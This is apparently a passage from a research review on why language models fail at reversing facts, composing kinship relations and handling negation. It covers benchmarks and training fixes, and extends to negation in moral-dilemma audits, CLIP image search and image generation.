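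The results depend heavily on how the text is reversed. Reversing every word, so that "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", worked for two-word names but reached only 2% accuracy for five-word ones. Keeping each name intact solved the problem. Gains on real knowledge were much smaller. Given a parent's name, a model with 1.4 billion weights named the celebrity within ten tries 10.4% of the time, up from 3.9%. This model was also poor at naming the parent from the celebrity, so it may have known few of the families.

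It is less clear whether such training teaches a model that facts are reversible or just gives it each fact a second time. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden words. On facts about fictional celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly and Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0%. When the researchers stopped hiding the first name in each fact, so that the model never had to predict it, both scores fell to zero. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably distinguish such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. The researchers conclude that the models had stored a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, though they acknowledge that their tests could have missed a more complicated link.

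Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to fix the reversal curse without training the model on the reversed facts. They added statements that are true by definition, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". For 100 invented couples, a one-billion-parameter Llama model then named the wife from the husband about half the time, up from almost never, and it did about as well with parents and children. The added sentences make the model predict "Alice", which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. Accuracy fell to 10% when names were three tokens long, and the models also learned a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

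The best evidence that left-to-right training can produce a reversible relation comes from models trained on invented families. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 families of ten people, described by eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. They trained small models from scratch on every fact about half the families, and on every fact except those stating who is whose father or mother for the other half. A model could still infer that Julian is Emily's father from the facts that Emily is his daughter and that he is somebody's husband.

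Success depended on weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks a model's weights, which discourages memorising each fact separately. Every model failed with little weight decay, while with more, some became almost perfect on the missing parents and others still failed, even though only their random starting weights differed. This kind of training therefore often produces the reversal curse, but not always. The successful models were trained on 500 complete families with identical relations, and it is uncertain how far the result carries over to ordinary text, where facts are scattered and incomplete.

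### What one-way learning means for "sibling"

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that sibling facts are no easier to reverse just because "sibling" is the same word in both directions. The order of the names mattered in their experiments, and the relation word hardly did. A model that has read only "Ann's sibling is Tom" has not been trained to produce "Ann" after "Tom's sibling is". The problem may never show for famous siblings, because people write about them in both orders. None of these experiments trained a model on only one direction of a sibling fact and then tested the other, so the difficulty with reversing sibling facts remains a prediction.

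Kim and colleagues also offer a clue to how a model might represent the relation. In their successful models, a formula that allows for several answers described all eight relations well, including "brother" and "sister". It gives every pair of people a score:

score(x, y) = xᵀMy

Here x and y are the vectors for two people, and M is a matrix for the relation. The score should be near 1 if the relation holds and near 0 otherwise. The formula can therefore give Ann a score of 1 with both Tom and Eve, and 0 with herself. Swapping the rows and columns of M gives the matrix for the reverse relation, so a symmetric relation such as "sibling" can use a matrix that stays the same when swapped. In the models that failed, this formula did little better than guessing among the three people in each family who could fill the role.

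However, one-way learning does not explain the Alice puzzle. The puzzle states all its facts in the prompt, and even GPT-3 could reverse a statement given there. A model does not have to recall anything from training to solve it, although leaving Alice out when counting her brother's sisters resembles a failure to reverse the relation.

### Finding a grandmother with one layer

The third explanation does apply to facts in the prompt. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot reliably combine two relations if the prompt names enough people. For example, a prompt might list the mothers of many children, then the mothers of those women, and ask who John's mother's mother is. If it says "John's mother is Helen" and "Helen's mother is Ruth", the answer is Ruth.

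The proof treats the layer as a conversation between three people. Grace has the first list, Faye has the second, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye know that the question is about John, and each can send Xavier a message, but they cannot talk to each other. Grace tells Xavier "Helen". Faye's job is harder because she does not know which woman Xavier will need to look up, so her message has to work for every woman it might be.

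If each of the n women could have any of n mothers, there are nⁿ possible lists. Telling them all apart takes n log₂ n bits. If the message is shorter, at least two lists must produce the same message. Xavier then cannot know which one Faye has, so he will answer some question wrong.

An attention layer faces the same restriction. Each head's output at the word "John" is a weighted average over the whole prompt, which splits into parts:

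output = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

F is the weighted sum over Faye's list, and F′ is the total of the weights on it. G, G′, X and X′ do the same for Grace's list and the question. The weights on Faye's sentences depend on "John" and on the sentences themselves, but not on the discovery that John's mother is Helen. Faye could therefore compute F and F′ alone. F consists of d numbers and F′ is one number, so with p bits per number and H heads, her message is H(d + 1)p bits long. The layer must fail on some prompts whenever

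H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The theorem assumes that the answer must appear at the word "John" after one layer. It is also less about composition than it first seems, because the proof doesn't count Grace's part and the difficulty lies entirely in Faye's look-up. Peng and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to a single question about where Einstein was born, if the answer must appear at the last word of the prompt.

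### Thousands of people and a family of ten

Real models are far from this limit when they read about one family. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads, and each head outputs 128 numbers. With 16 bits per number, Faye's message could be 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits long. A list for ten people needs only 33 bits, and one for 500 people, the larger size used in PhantomWiki, needs about 4,500. The theorem doesn't apply until the list reaches about 5,300 people. Even at 6,000, it guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 4%.

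Llama also has 32 layers. The proof no longer works with even two, because the first can copy "Helen" to John's position and the second can use "Helen" to look up Ruth. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to deeper models by treating each layer as a round of messages, but it needs a longer chain of functions. Peng and colleagues also show that transformers with any fixed number of layers cannot solve certain problems at every size, unless two classes of problem that most theorists believe to be different are the same. One such problem is whether a chain of steps connects two points, which resembles asking whether one person is another's ancestor. The result does not establish at what size the failures begin.

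Written steps help for much the same reason as extra layers. Once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", it can start the next look-up from "Helen". Very long chains may need many such steps. Peng and colleagues proved that, for one layer, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). With Llama's dimensions, this quantity exceeds one only above about 65,000 people, so the bound does not prevent a model from solving a family puzzle either.

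Peng and colleagues also give examples in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard made mistakes about three or four people, even when they could reason step by step. Told that Aig is the son of Bef and Caf is the son of Aig, all three said that Aig has grandchildren, though the facts don't show whether he does. The theorem cannot explain mistakes about so few people. The models only had to notice that a fact was missing, not combine two relations successfully.

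The pattern of errors also doesn't fit a capacity limit. If capacity were the problem, failures would depend on the number of people and steps, and rewording the problem would make little difference. But Gemma 4 31B succeeded on Pashby's invented words when it was given a list of possible answers, and GPT-4 sometimes solved the Alice puzzle and sometimes failed, even though the family had fewer than ten children. These models had enough capacity but did not use it reliably.

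The theory is more useful for long chains. A model that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers for its look-ups, so some chains must be too long for it. This may contribute to the low scores on PhantomWiki's 15-step questions, but accumulated errors could produce the same decline. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a new kind of attention that avoids the one-layer limit. Training otherwise identical models with standard attention and the new kind, and comparing them on families of different sizes, would show whether the limit matters in practice.

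Training may be a bigger obstacle to composition than capacity. Zhu and colleagues' result about A, B and C concerns links that a model does not learn, regardless of its capacity. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) also supports this. Models drew conclusions from pairs of general statements, such as "All X include Y", much better when the statements were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Results improved further when the training data included conclusions that a model had drawn from statements in its prompt.

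### Do neural networks lack systematic relations?

These failures revive a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn against neural networks as models of the mind. They argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Their explanation was that the mind combines symbols according to rules, so either name can fill either place. A network that learns associations might learn to understand one sentence but not the other.

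The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took up the argument in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* and again in 2023, when the reversal curse was reported. He holds that a rule such as "if x is y's parent, y is x's child" needs variables that can stand for anyone, including people not in the training data. Without explicit variables, he argues, a network can generalise only to cases close to those it was trained on. He regarded the reversal curse as a clear instance of the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn had described.

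Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument only partly fits the reversal curse, because it is about which thoughts a mind can have, not which facts a model can recall. A model that cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son can still understand a sentence that names him. Marcus acknowledges that models succeed when the fact is in the prompt, but objects that an abstraction available then should also be available when the model recalls a fact from training.

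In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) reply that language does not follow strict rules. They argue that people combine flexible patterns whose meanings depend on context, and that models may do the same. They point out that green tea is more yellow than green, and that GPT-4o could suggest sensible meanings for "a blonky gravimin" without any built-in grammar. This is a good defence of models that interpret an odd negation as a slip or a rhetorical question. It is a weak defence of failures on "sibling", because if Ann is Tom's sibling, then Tom is Ann's sibling in any context.

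Experiments provide stronger evidence that networks can learn to handle relations systematically, at least in the settings tested. The networks that succeeded in Kim and colleagues' experiments had no built-in variables, yet they learned relations that worked in both directions and applied them to facts they had never seen. Pashby's models could use invented relation words almost perfectly once they had room to reason.

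Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably have answered that it is not enough for a network to be able to be systematic, because they wanted a theory on which a mind could hardly fail to be. Kim and colleagues trained several networks with the same data and settings, and only some of them learned the rule, which supports Fodor and Pylyshyn on that point. But Piaget's interviews with children showed that people do not acquire the logic of kinship automatically either.

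## Prompting and training changes that try to fix the failures

Neural networks can learn to handle negation and family relations, but ordinary training does not reliably teach them to. Researchers have tried further training and different ways of presenting the problem to the model. Almost any targeted training raises scores on its own test, so the most important results are on tasks that the fix was not designed for.

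### Making the original answer unlikely

Training normally raises the probability of the word that comes next. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of a chosen word instead. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, applied it to BERT. They took sentences from Wikipedia and negated them with grammatical rules. BERT then received both versions together, for example "Humans have a rational soul" followed by "Humans do not have a rational", with the last word hidden. If p is the probability that BERT gives to "soul" in the second sentence, the quantity to minimise is

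loss = −log(1 − p)

The penalty is close to zero when p, the probability BERT gives to the wrong word, is small, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The first sentence says that people have rational souls, because "soul" is a wrong ending for the negated sentence only if they do. When the researchers left the first sentence out, the results were poor. They also trained BERT on affirmative copies of sentences and penalised any departure from its original predictions, so that it would not forget how to complete ordinary text.

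They tested the model on Kassner and Schütze's negated statements, none of which it had seen in training. Averaged over four groups of statements, the share that BERT completed with the word it should have avoided fell from 9.0% to just under 4%, and its accuracy on the affirmative versions hardly changed. Learning about negation explains only part of this drop. In one group, errors fell from 8.6% to 2.1%, but they also fell to 5.0% in a control model trained only to preserve its predictions. In the group with the most errors, unlikelihood training cut them from 21.4% to 11.9%, while the control did not improve.

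Some of the new answers were good. After "iOS is not developed by", BERT's first choice changed from "Apple" to "Microsoft". But after "Charles Nodier did not die in", its first choice changed from "Paris" to "vain", with "error" and "doubt" ranked next. The loss lowers the probability of one word but does not determine which word should replace it.

The benefit carried over unevenly to a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on negated items rose from 65.5% to 74.5% on a small dataset, but by only 1.8 and 0.3 points on two much larger ones. BERT had to be fine-tuned on each dataset first, and Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the longer fine-tuning on the large ones erased what it had learned about negation. Mixing more unlikelihood examples into the fine-tuning did not help.

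### Telling the model to watch for "not"

Prompting takes fewer resources than training because it doesn't change the model's weights. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) added a sentence or two to García-Ferrero and colleagues' true-or-false questions. They told the model to pay attention to words like "not", "no" and "never" in one version, warned it about negation and distractors (sentences that don't make sense) in another, and told it that it was an expert on negation in two others.

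The best overall gain was 3.2 percentage points, from 57.8% to 60.9%, for IBM's small Granite 3.0 2B. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B gained 1.7 points from the warning about distractors but scored lower with each of the other three additions. Just swapping the order of the warning and the question changed another Qwen model's score by 2.2 points, so gains of this size are fragile.

A much larger gain, 25 points, applies only to sentences built around distractors, such as "A use may be a document in certain contexts". Granite's accuracy on these rose from 7.2% to 32.4%, which is still worse than guessing. The rise may reflect a change in which answer the model gives more often. GPT-2 Large scored 86% on the same sentences but 50% overall, as would a model that gave one answer most of the time, if that answer was usually correct for this group. When told to look for negative words, Qwen2.5 14B also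 improved on the distractor sentences, from 19.3% to 30.0%, but its overall accuracy fell slightly, so it must have done worse on other sentences.

Asking for written reasoning helps more. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) measured how often a model answered a question correctly and then repeated that answer when the question was negated. They tested yes-or-no, multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-answer questions. Prompting Claude 3.5 Haiku to reason step by step lowered its average across the four formats from 40.8% of all questions to 29.0%. The three other models also improved on average, though ChatGPT got worse on yes-or-no questions. Letting three models debate lowered the average to 24.5%, while a majority vote among them left it at 46.5%, worse than two of the three alone.

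Negated worked examples helped in some question formats and hurt in others. Kim, Koo and Lim gave Llama 3.1 eight examples, either all negated or all plain. After the negated examples, it repeated itself less often on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but more often on fill-in-the-blank questions (61.4% of the time, compared with 55.7% after the plain ones). A model that had learned from the examples how to handle negation in general should have improved in all three formats.

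Kim, Koo and Lim also found a large benefit from training a model to reason at length. On free-answer questions, such as one asking who did not burn his guitar at a 1967 festival, the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B gave the answer to the question without "not" 46.9% of the time, while the reasoning version did so 17.4% of the time. Accuracy on questions without negation fell by about three points. The comparison covers only one small model and one question format, but the questions closely resemble those of Yoon and colleagues, whose results do not settle what effect reasoning has.

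### More negation in the training text

If models handle "not" badly because they have seen too few useful examples, more examples should help. Wang, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Commonsense Knowledge with Negation*, built two collections with over two million if-then statements, about 1.6 million of which contain a negation. They took statements from existing collections of everyday knowledge, such as "if a person is hungry, the person wants to eat food", and had a language model negate the first part, the second part or both.

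Negating a true statement may make it false, leave it true or make it unclear, so the researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to label each new statement. Its labels matched those of human annotators on only 64% of a test set. Its "valid" labels were correct 70% of the time, and its "invalid" labels were correct 79% of the time. The researchers then chose groups for training in which negating one part of a statement reversed its label and negating the other part did not. A model trained on these groups can't succeed by treating every "not" as a sign that the statement is false.

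Despite its noisy labels, the training also raised scores on CondaQA, the reading test with edited passages. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 68.7% to 71.5% and Qwen2 7B from 65.1% to 69.7%. Controls trained on the older collections fell by about one point each, so extra training on everyday knowledge was not enough to raise scores. The reported gains are slightly inflated because they are for whichever of the two new collections worked better. Using a bigger model also helped more than this training did, since Llama 3.1 70B scored 77.5% without it.

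Another approach needs no labels. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) trained a model to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. After "The weather report showed sunny skies", the answer is yes, because the text continues "But it didn't stay that way." *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) extended this to 1.8 million examples and 214 negation cues, including prefixes and suffixes as in "uncomfortable" and "careless". The model is never shown the negated sentence during this training, so at best it learns when writers are likely to deny something, not what the denial rules out.

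RoBERTa's accuracy on CondaQA rose from 54.1% to 68.0%, but most of that gain probably has little to do with negation. A control model given ordinary training on sentence order reached 63.9%, and Wang and colleagues got 64.9% from RoBERTa with no extra training beyond CondaQA's own examples. The gains for newer models were slight, at 1.5 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.7 for the 3B version, which could be chance.

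Training on negative prefixes and suffixes produced the largest gains on CondaQA and also improved answers to questions about other kinds of cue. Tan and Blanco suggest that variety is one reason, since their material contained 167 cues of this kind but only 11 multiword cues, such as "no longer". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also concludes that variety matters more than quantity. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) found that training on artificial examples improved search models on negation but made them worse at ordinary search.

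### Amplifying the model's own correction

Yoon and colleagues designed a training method around their finding that models correct for "not" in the right direction but too weakly. In adaptive logit inversion training, or ALiT, the model learns from an exaggerated version of its own behaviour. Before training, a frozen copy of the model answers the plain question and the negated one, and the researchers record the scores (logits) for each possible first token of the answer. They then extend the change between the two:

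target score = plain score + β × (negated score − plain score)

With β = 1, the target is the model's existing output for the negated question. A larger β moves the target further in the same direction. The method uses the smallest β at which some other answer leads the original answer by as much as the original led the runner-up on the plain question. The following numbers are invented.

| | Madrid | Paris |
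|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 10 | 6 |
| Negated question | 8 | 7 |
| Target (β = 2⅔) | 4.7 | 8.7 |

On the plain question, Madrid leads by 4, which makes it about 55 times as probable as Paris. Adding "not" narrows the lead to 1, so the model still answers "Madrid". In the target, Paris leads by 4. If the model had been more confident in Madrid, with scores of 12 and 10 instead of 10 and 8, the target would have needed a lead of 6 and β would have been 4. Training then moves the model's prediction on the negated question towards the target, while a penalty keeps its answers to plain questions the same.

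ALiT can only strengthen a correction that the model already makes. If "not" doesn't change the scores, or changes them in a way that can't produce the required lead, β stays at 1 and the model learns nothing new from that question. So if ALiT works, the model already had the ability in some form.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and compared four methods. The first three columns of numbers show results for new PopQA questions, and the last three show results for the other five sources, which include images and invented families. Variety is 100% minus the most common answer's share for each kind of question.

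| Method | Answer changed | Right type | Variety | Answer changed, other sources | Right type, other sources | Variety, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100% | 8.0% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
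| Preference training (DPO) | 100% | 42.8% | 73.6% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Each method changed accuracy on the plain questions by less than one point. Average scores on four general tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and following instructions stayed within about one point of the original 78.0%.

### Three other ways to change an answer

Unlikelihood training and preference training nearly always removed the original answer, but about half of the replacements were the wrong type. Their formulas may explain this, since unlikelihood training penalises "Madrid" without rewarding any alternative. The model may therefore just as easily switch to a word that isn't a city, as BERT did with "vain".

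Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does name an alternative. It compares how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer:

change in preference = log(new p(Rome) / old p(Rome)) − log(new p(Madrid) / old p(Madrid))

The objective depends only on how probable Rome is relative to Madrid. If Rome becomes 10 times less probable and Madrid 1,000 times less probable, the preference for Rome increases as much as it would if Rome became 100 times more probable and Madrid stayed the same. The model can therefore satisfy the objective while both cities lose probability to irrelevant outputs.

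Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to give a specific answer, which the researchers took at random from another question of the same kind. For the capital of Spain, it might be Rome one time and Oslo the next. This keeps the model's answers in the right category, but the best prediction it can learn is a nearly even spread of probability over many cities. If the software then picks the most likely city, a tiny preference for one city will make it the answer almost every time. On PopQA, the most common answer to each kind of question made up 92% of answers.

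One favourite answer can be right for nearly every question, so the lack of variety is not in itself an error. By the first two measures, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than ALiT on the other five sources. But it taught the model what to say after "not" better than what to exclude. When the favourite was the answer to reject, fine-tuning lowered the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while in all other cases it raised the rate from 53.2% to 94.8%.

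ALiT improved both groups, and Yoon and colleagues report 40.2% where the favourite was the answer to reject and 67.1% elsewhere. These figures are puzzling because both are well below ALiT's overall rates of 85.0% and 96.6%. Different ways of averaging might account for the gap, but Yoon and colleagues don't explain it, so it is unclear how well ALiT handles the hardest cases.

The comparison also put the older methods at some disadvantage. In Hosseini and colleagues' unlikelihood training, the affirmative sentence came before the negated one, but the version tested here left it out. DPO was applied without a first round of ordinary fine-tuning, which might have kept the model's answers in the right category. No version of ALiT used the same margin for every question, so the results do not show whether adjusting the margin for confidence, the idea behind the method, helps.

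### Drawing the family before reasoning about it

The main remedies for kinship questions leave the model unchanged and give it less to do at once. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Path-of-Thoughts. A language model first turns the story into a graph, with people as points and their relations as links. An ordinary search program then finds every route between the two people in the question. Finally, either the language model or a logic program with hand-written rules, such as "a grandson's sister is a granddaughter", works out the relation along each route.

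The table shows accuracy on CLUTRR's family stories. "Several attempts" means the model reasoned step by step more than once and gave its most frequent answer.

| Model | Direct answer | Several attempts | Graph, model reasons | Graph, logic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 24.2% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 59.4% | 61.9% | 67.7% |
| o1-mini | 58.4% | 64.6% | 58.5% | 65.9% |
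| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 28.6% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 73.2% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

The graph helped GPT-5 a great deal when its reasoning budget was small, but not at all when the budget was larger. A larger reasoning budget similarly closed the gap in Pashby's experiment. Much of the graph's benefit comes from the route-finding step. Without that step, GPT-4o's accuracy with the graph fell from 61.9% to 50.7%, presumably because irrelevant relatives made the graph harder to use. The logic program's accuracy fell by only half a point without the step.

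With the logic program, very different models all scored between 65% and 73%, possibly because the test itself limits scores. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues found that some of CLUTRR's official answers were wrong or incomplete. They also gave credit if any one of several proposed answers was right, which favours a method that follows several routes.

The same study applied the general scheme to other relations, including directions such as "north of", but the hand-written rules do not carry over. For Chinese, which has more than 500 kinship titles, the researchers wrote no rules and relied on the language model. GPT-4o then solved 52 of 73 stories (71.2%), compared with 50 (68.5%) with step-by-step reasoning.

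Smaller models have trouble with the first step. In *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026) had three small models extract the facts from CLUTRR stories and pass those facts to a separate network trained on family graphs, which returned its top prediction as a hint.

| Contents of the prompt | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
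|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 7.5% | 16.1% | 13.5% |
| Story and the true facts | 8.2% | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| Story and the model's own facts | 6.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| Story and a hint based on those facts | 12.6% | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| Story and the correct answer as a hint | 34.2% | 62.8% | 59.2% |

The graph network was right 60.7% of the time when it received the true facts and 24.9% when it received facts extracted by Gemma 3 4B. On average, the extracted lists contained about 71% of the true facts. If each fact had an independent 71% chance of being extracted, a two-step chain would be complete about half the time and a ten-step chain about 3% of the time.

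Kelesis and colleagues conclude that extracting the facts is the bottleneck, which is true of the graph network. But the language models gained at most five points when given a perfect list of facts, so they could not combine the facts either. They often failed even when the prompt included the correct answer. Some of these errors must come from disregarding the hint or not giving the answer in the required form, which have little to do with kinship.

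Neither study tested the Alice puzzle. These methods would be awkward to apply to it because most of the siblings have no names and the answer is a number, not a relation between two people.

### Learning the test or learning the concept

Tan and Blanco show that a high score can be misleading. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the training portions of two tests of inference from negated sentences, and accuracy passed 99% on several parts. When they instead trained the models on a large general collection of inferences, both scored 6.0% on one of those tests. Their negation training raised this to 21.5% at best. The near-perfect scores therefore came from practice on the test's own patterns. Similarly, the small Llama learned to solve the Alice puzzle after fine-tuning but still failed a close variant.

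ALiT has done well on a harder test, in which training on facts improved answers about pictures and invented people. But all six sources negate their questions in the same four ways, and the right response is almost always another answer of the same type. A model could do well by learning just that rule. It would then get a question such as "What is the capital of Spain, which is not in Africa?" wrong, because the answer is still Madrid. It would also fail on double negation and on the four-option test of So and colleagues, where the main difficulty is the scope of the negation. If a model trained with ALiT improved on all of these without training on them, that would be strong evidence that it had learned more than a format.

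Patching the trained model could provide further evidence. Before ALiT training, "not" affected Gemma's answer mainly through the words that name the category. If ALiT strengthened this route, that would suggest the model had learned to use the same ability better. A strong new path directly from "not" to the answer would look more like a shortcut.

For kinship, a fair test would train a model on some relations and evaluate it on others. The training might cover parents, siblings and grandparents in English, and the evaluation might use invented words to describe cousins or ask how many sisters a brother in a family has. A control group should receive the same amount of training on problems of equal length about another subject, such as directions, because models can also improve by learning to write out their steps and format the answer correctly.

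## Negation failures in instructions, image models and search

People use negation to tell software what not to do, what to leave out of a picture and what to exclude from a search. These uses are more natural than asking what is not the capital of Spain, and mistakes could matter more. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests that researchers built to resemble real use. Some tested commercial products, but the only failure the researchers document outside a test is a Google search result about seizures.

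### Should he rob the store?

In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Each prompt ended with a proposal, such as "He should not rob the store", and the model had to answer "agree" or "disagree". Each model answered four wordings of each proposal 30 times.

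Elkins and Chun counted a model as endorsing the robbery if it agreed that he should rob the store or disagreed that he should not. A consistent model would have the same endorsement rate for both wordings. The table uses the robbery as an example, but the figures are averages over all the dilemmas.

| Proposal | Four small open models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
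| He should rob the store | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not rob the store | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The paper first presented the 77% and 100% as the rates at which open-source models endorse prohibited actions, and Hasan and colleagues repeat that description. But the open-source group was four models with one to four billion parameters each. The Chinese models, which the paper classes as commercial, also have downloadable weights, so the comparison is mainly between very small models and larger ones.

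The scoring also makes the small models' answers look stranger than they were. An endorsement rate of 77% for "should not" means that the models agreed with that proposal 23% of the time, almost the same as the 24% for "should". They disagreed with most proposals of every kind. A model that ignored "not" would produce this pattern, but so would one that tended to answer "disagree" whatever the proposal. Qwen3 0.6B showed a similar bias in Hasan and colleagues' test, where it answered "yes" to nearly everything.

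In a revised version, Elkins and Chun had two people read 198 responses, including the reasons the models gave. Of the 102 responses that the original method scored as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the action, and in 25 of those the model's reasoning opposed it. The prompt never defined "agree", and it made models give their decision before their reasons. A model that opposed robbery could easily have written "disagree" to mean that it disagreed with robbing the store.

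This correction changes the main result. Under the original scoring, the average endorsement rate across all 16 models rises from about 28% for "should" to 42% for "should not" and 65% for the longer negated proposal. The corresponding estimates based on human reading are 34%, 26% and 42%. The sample read by humans is small, but it shows no sign that a simple "not" made models favour the action. Elkins and Chun now call their original rates upper bounds.

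Commercial models still gave inconsistent answers. In the robbery dilemma, the US models endorsed "should" 40% of the time, "should not" 98% of the time, and the longer negated proposal 0% of the time. These rates are hard to reconcile if they all measure support for robbery. Across all the dilemmas, the gap between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates averaged 71 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18 for GPT-5.1. For Grok 4.1, it averaged 47 points without reasoning and 20 with it.

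One of the paper's examples is not a failure, because the models' answers were consistent. Small models endorsed firing on a building in 100% of cases, whether the proposal was that the soldier should fire or that he should not. Elkins and Chun write that these models ignored the negation, but under their own scoring the models agreed with the first proposal and disagreed with the second.

A companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), tested 23 models on the same four wordings and asked them to think through the ethics first. Some models still had endorsement rates of 80% to 97% for negated proposals, but the audit does not settle the matter because it used the same scoring method.

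In both audits, models judged proposals about what somebody else should do, so neither tested whether models obey prohibitions. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that following an instruction is a different task. *Don't Think of the White Bear* comes closer to testing this by measuring the probability that nine models gave to a forbidden word after an instruction such as "do not mention X". Text that distracted by its meaning raised that probability most, while repetition helped models suppress the word.

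### Why "no dog" can look like "dog"

Many image search tools rely on models like CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns an image into one vector, v, and a caption into another, c, and measures how well they match by the angle between them:

match = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)

CLIP's training raises the match between each image and its own caption and lowers its match with other captions. Captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% contain a negation. A caption with the word "dog" therefore nearly always belongs to a picture of a dog, and CLIP can pair the two without learning what "no" means. If "a dog" and "no dog" have almost the same vector, every image matches both about equally well. A search for a beach with no dogs may then favour beaches with dogs, because those images match both "beach" and "dogs".

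Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found this overlap when they compared CLIP's vectors for affirmative and negated captions. ConCLIP, a version trained specifically on negation, separated negated captions from affirmative ones but gave all the negated captions similar vectors, whichever object they negated. A text-only model's vectors distinguished captions both by object and by negation, so a single vector can hold both kinds of information.

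Their benchmark has about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In one task, a model searches for an image using a caption that also mentions something absent from it. In the other, it chooses the correct caption from four. The table shows CLIP's results on a standard set of photographs, before and after further training. A search succeeds if the right image is among the first five results.

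| Further training | Ordinary searches | Searches with a negation | Choosing a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negations | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negations, plus four-option questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Negation made image searches only moderately worse, probably because the rest of the caption still described the right image. Choosing a caption, where guessing would score 25%, was much harder. On another set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negated. It often chose a caption that denied something plainly in the picture, as it would if it matched the noun and ignored the "not". Versions with up to 632 million weights did no better than one with 86 million.

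Training CLIP on captions containing negation raised its success rate on negated searches by 9.8 points, but training it on ordinary captions raised the rate by 6.5, so only about a third of the gain came from the negations. The evidence that negated captions help is stronger for choosing the right caption for an image, because training on ordinary captions made CLIP worse at that task. Even so, the best version chose correctly only slightly more than half the time, after training on questions in the same format as the test.

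Alhamoud and colleagues tested research models, not products in use, which matters most for their medical results. Two models lost 15.8 and 33.2 points when a question about X-rays involved negation. CONCH, which lost 33.2, was built for images of tissue samples, so its score is weak evidence about the software a radiologist might use.

### Leaving something out of a picture

Image generators have a similar weakness, and mentioning an unwanted thing can make it more likely to appear. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that adding "without" and the name of the unwanted thing to FLUX-dev prompts lowered the score for keeping it out from 14.4 to 3.9. In some cases, the thing appeared only after the prompt asked for its absence. A method that suppressed it inside the model scored 86.9, so the model could produce pictures without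 it.

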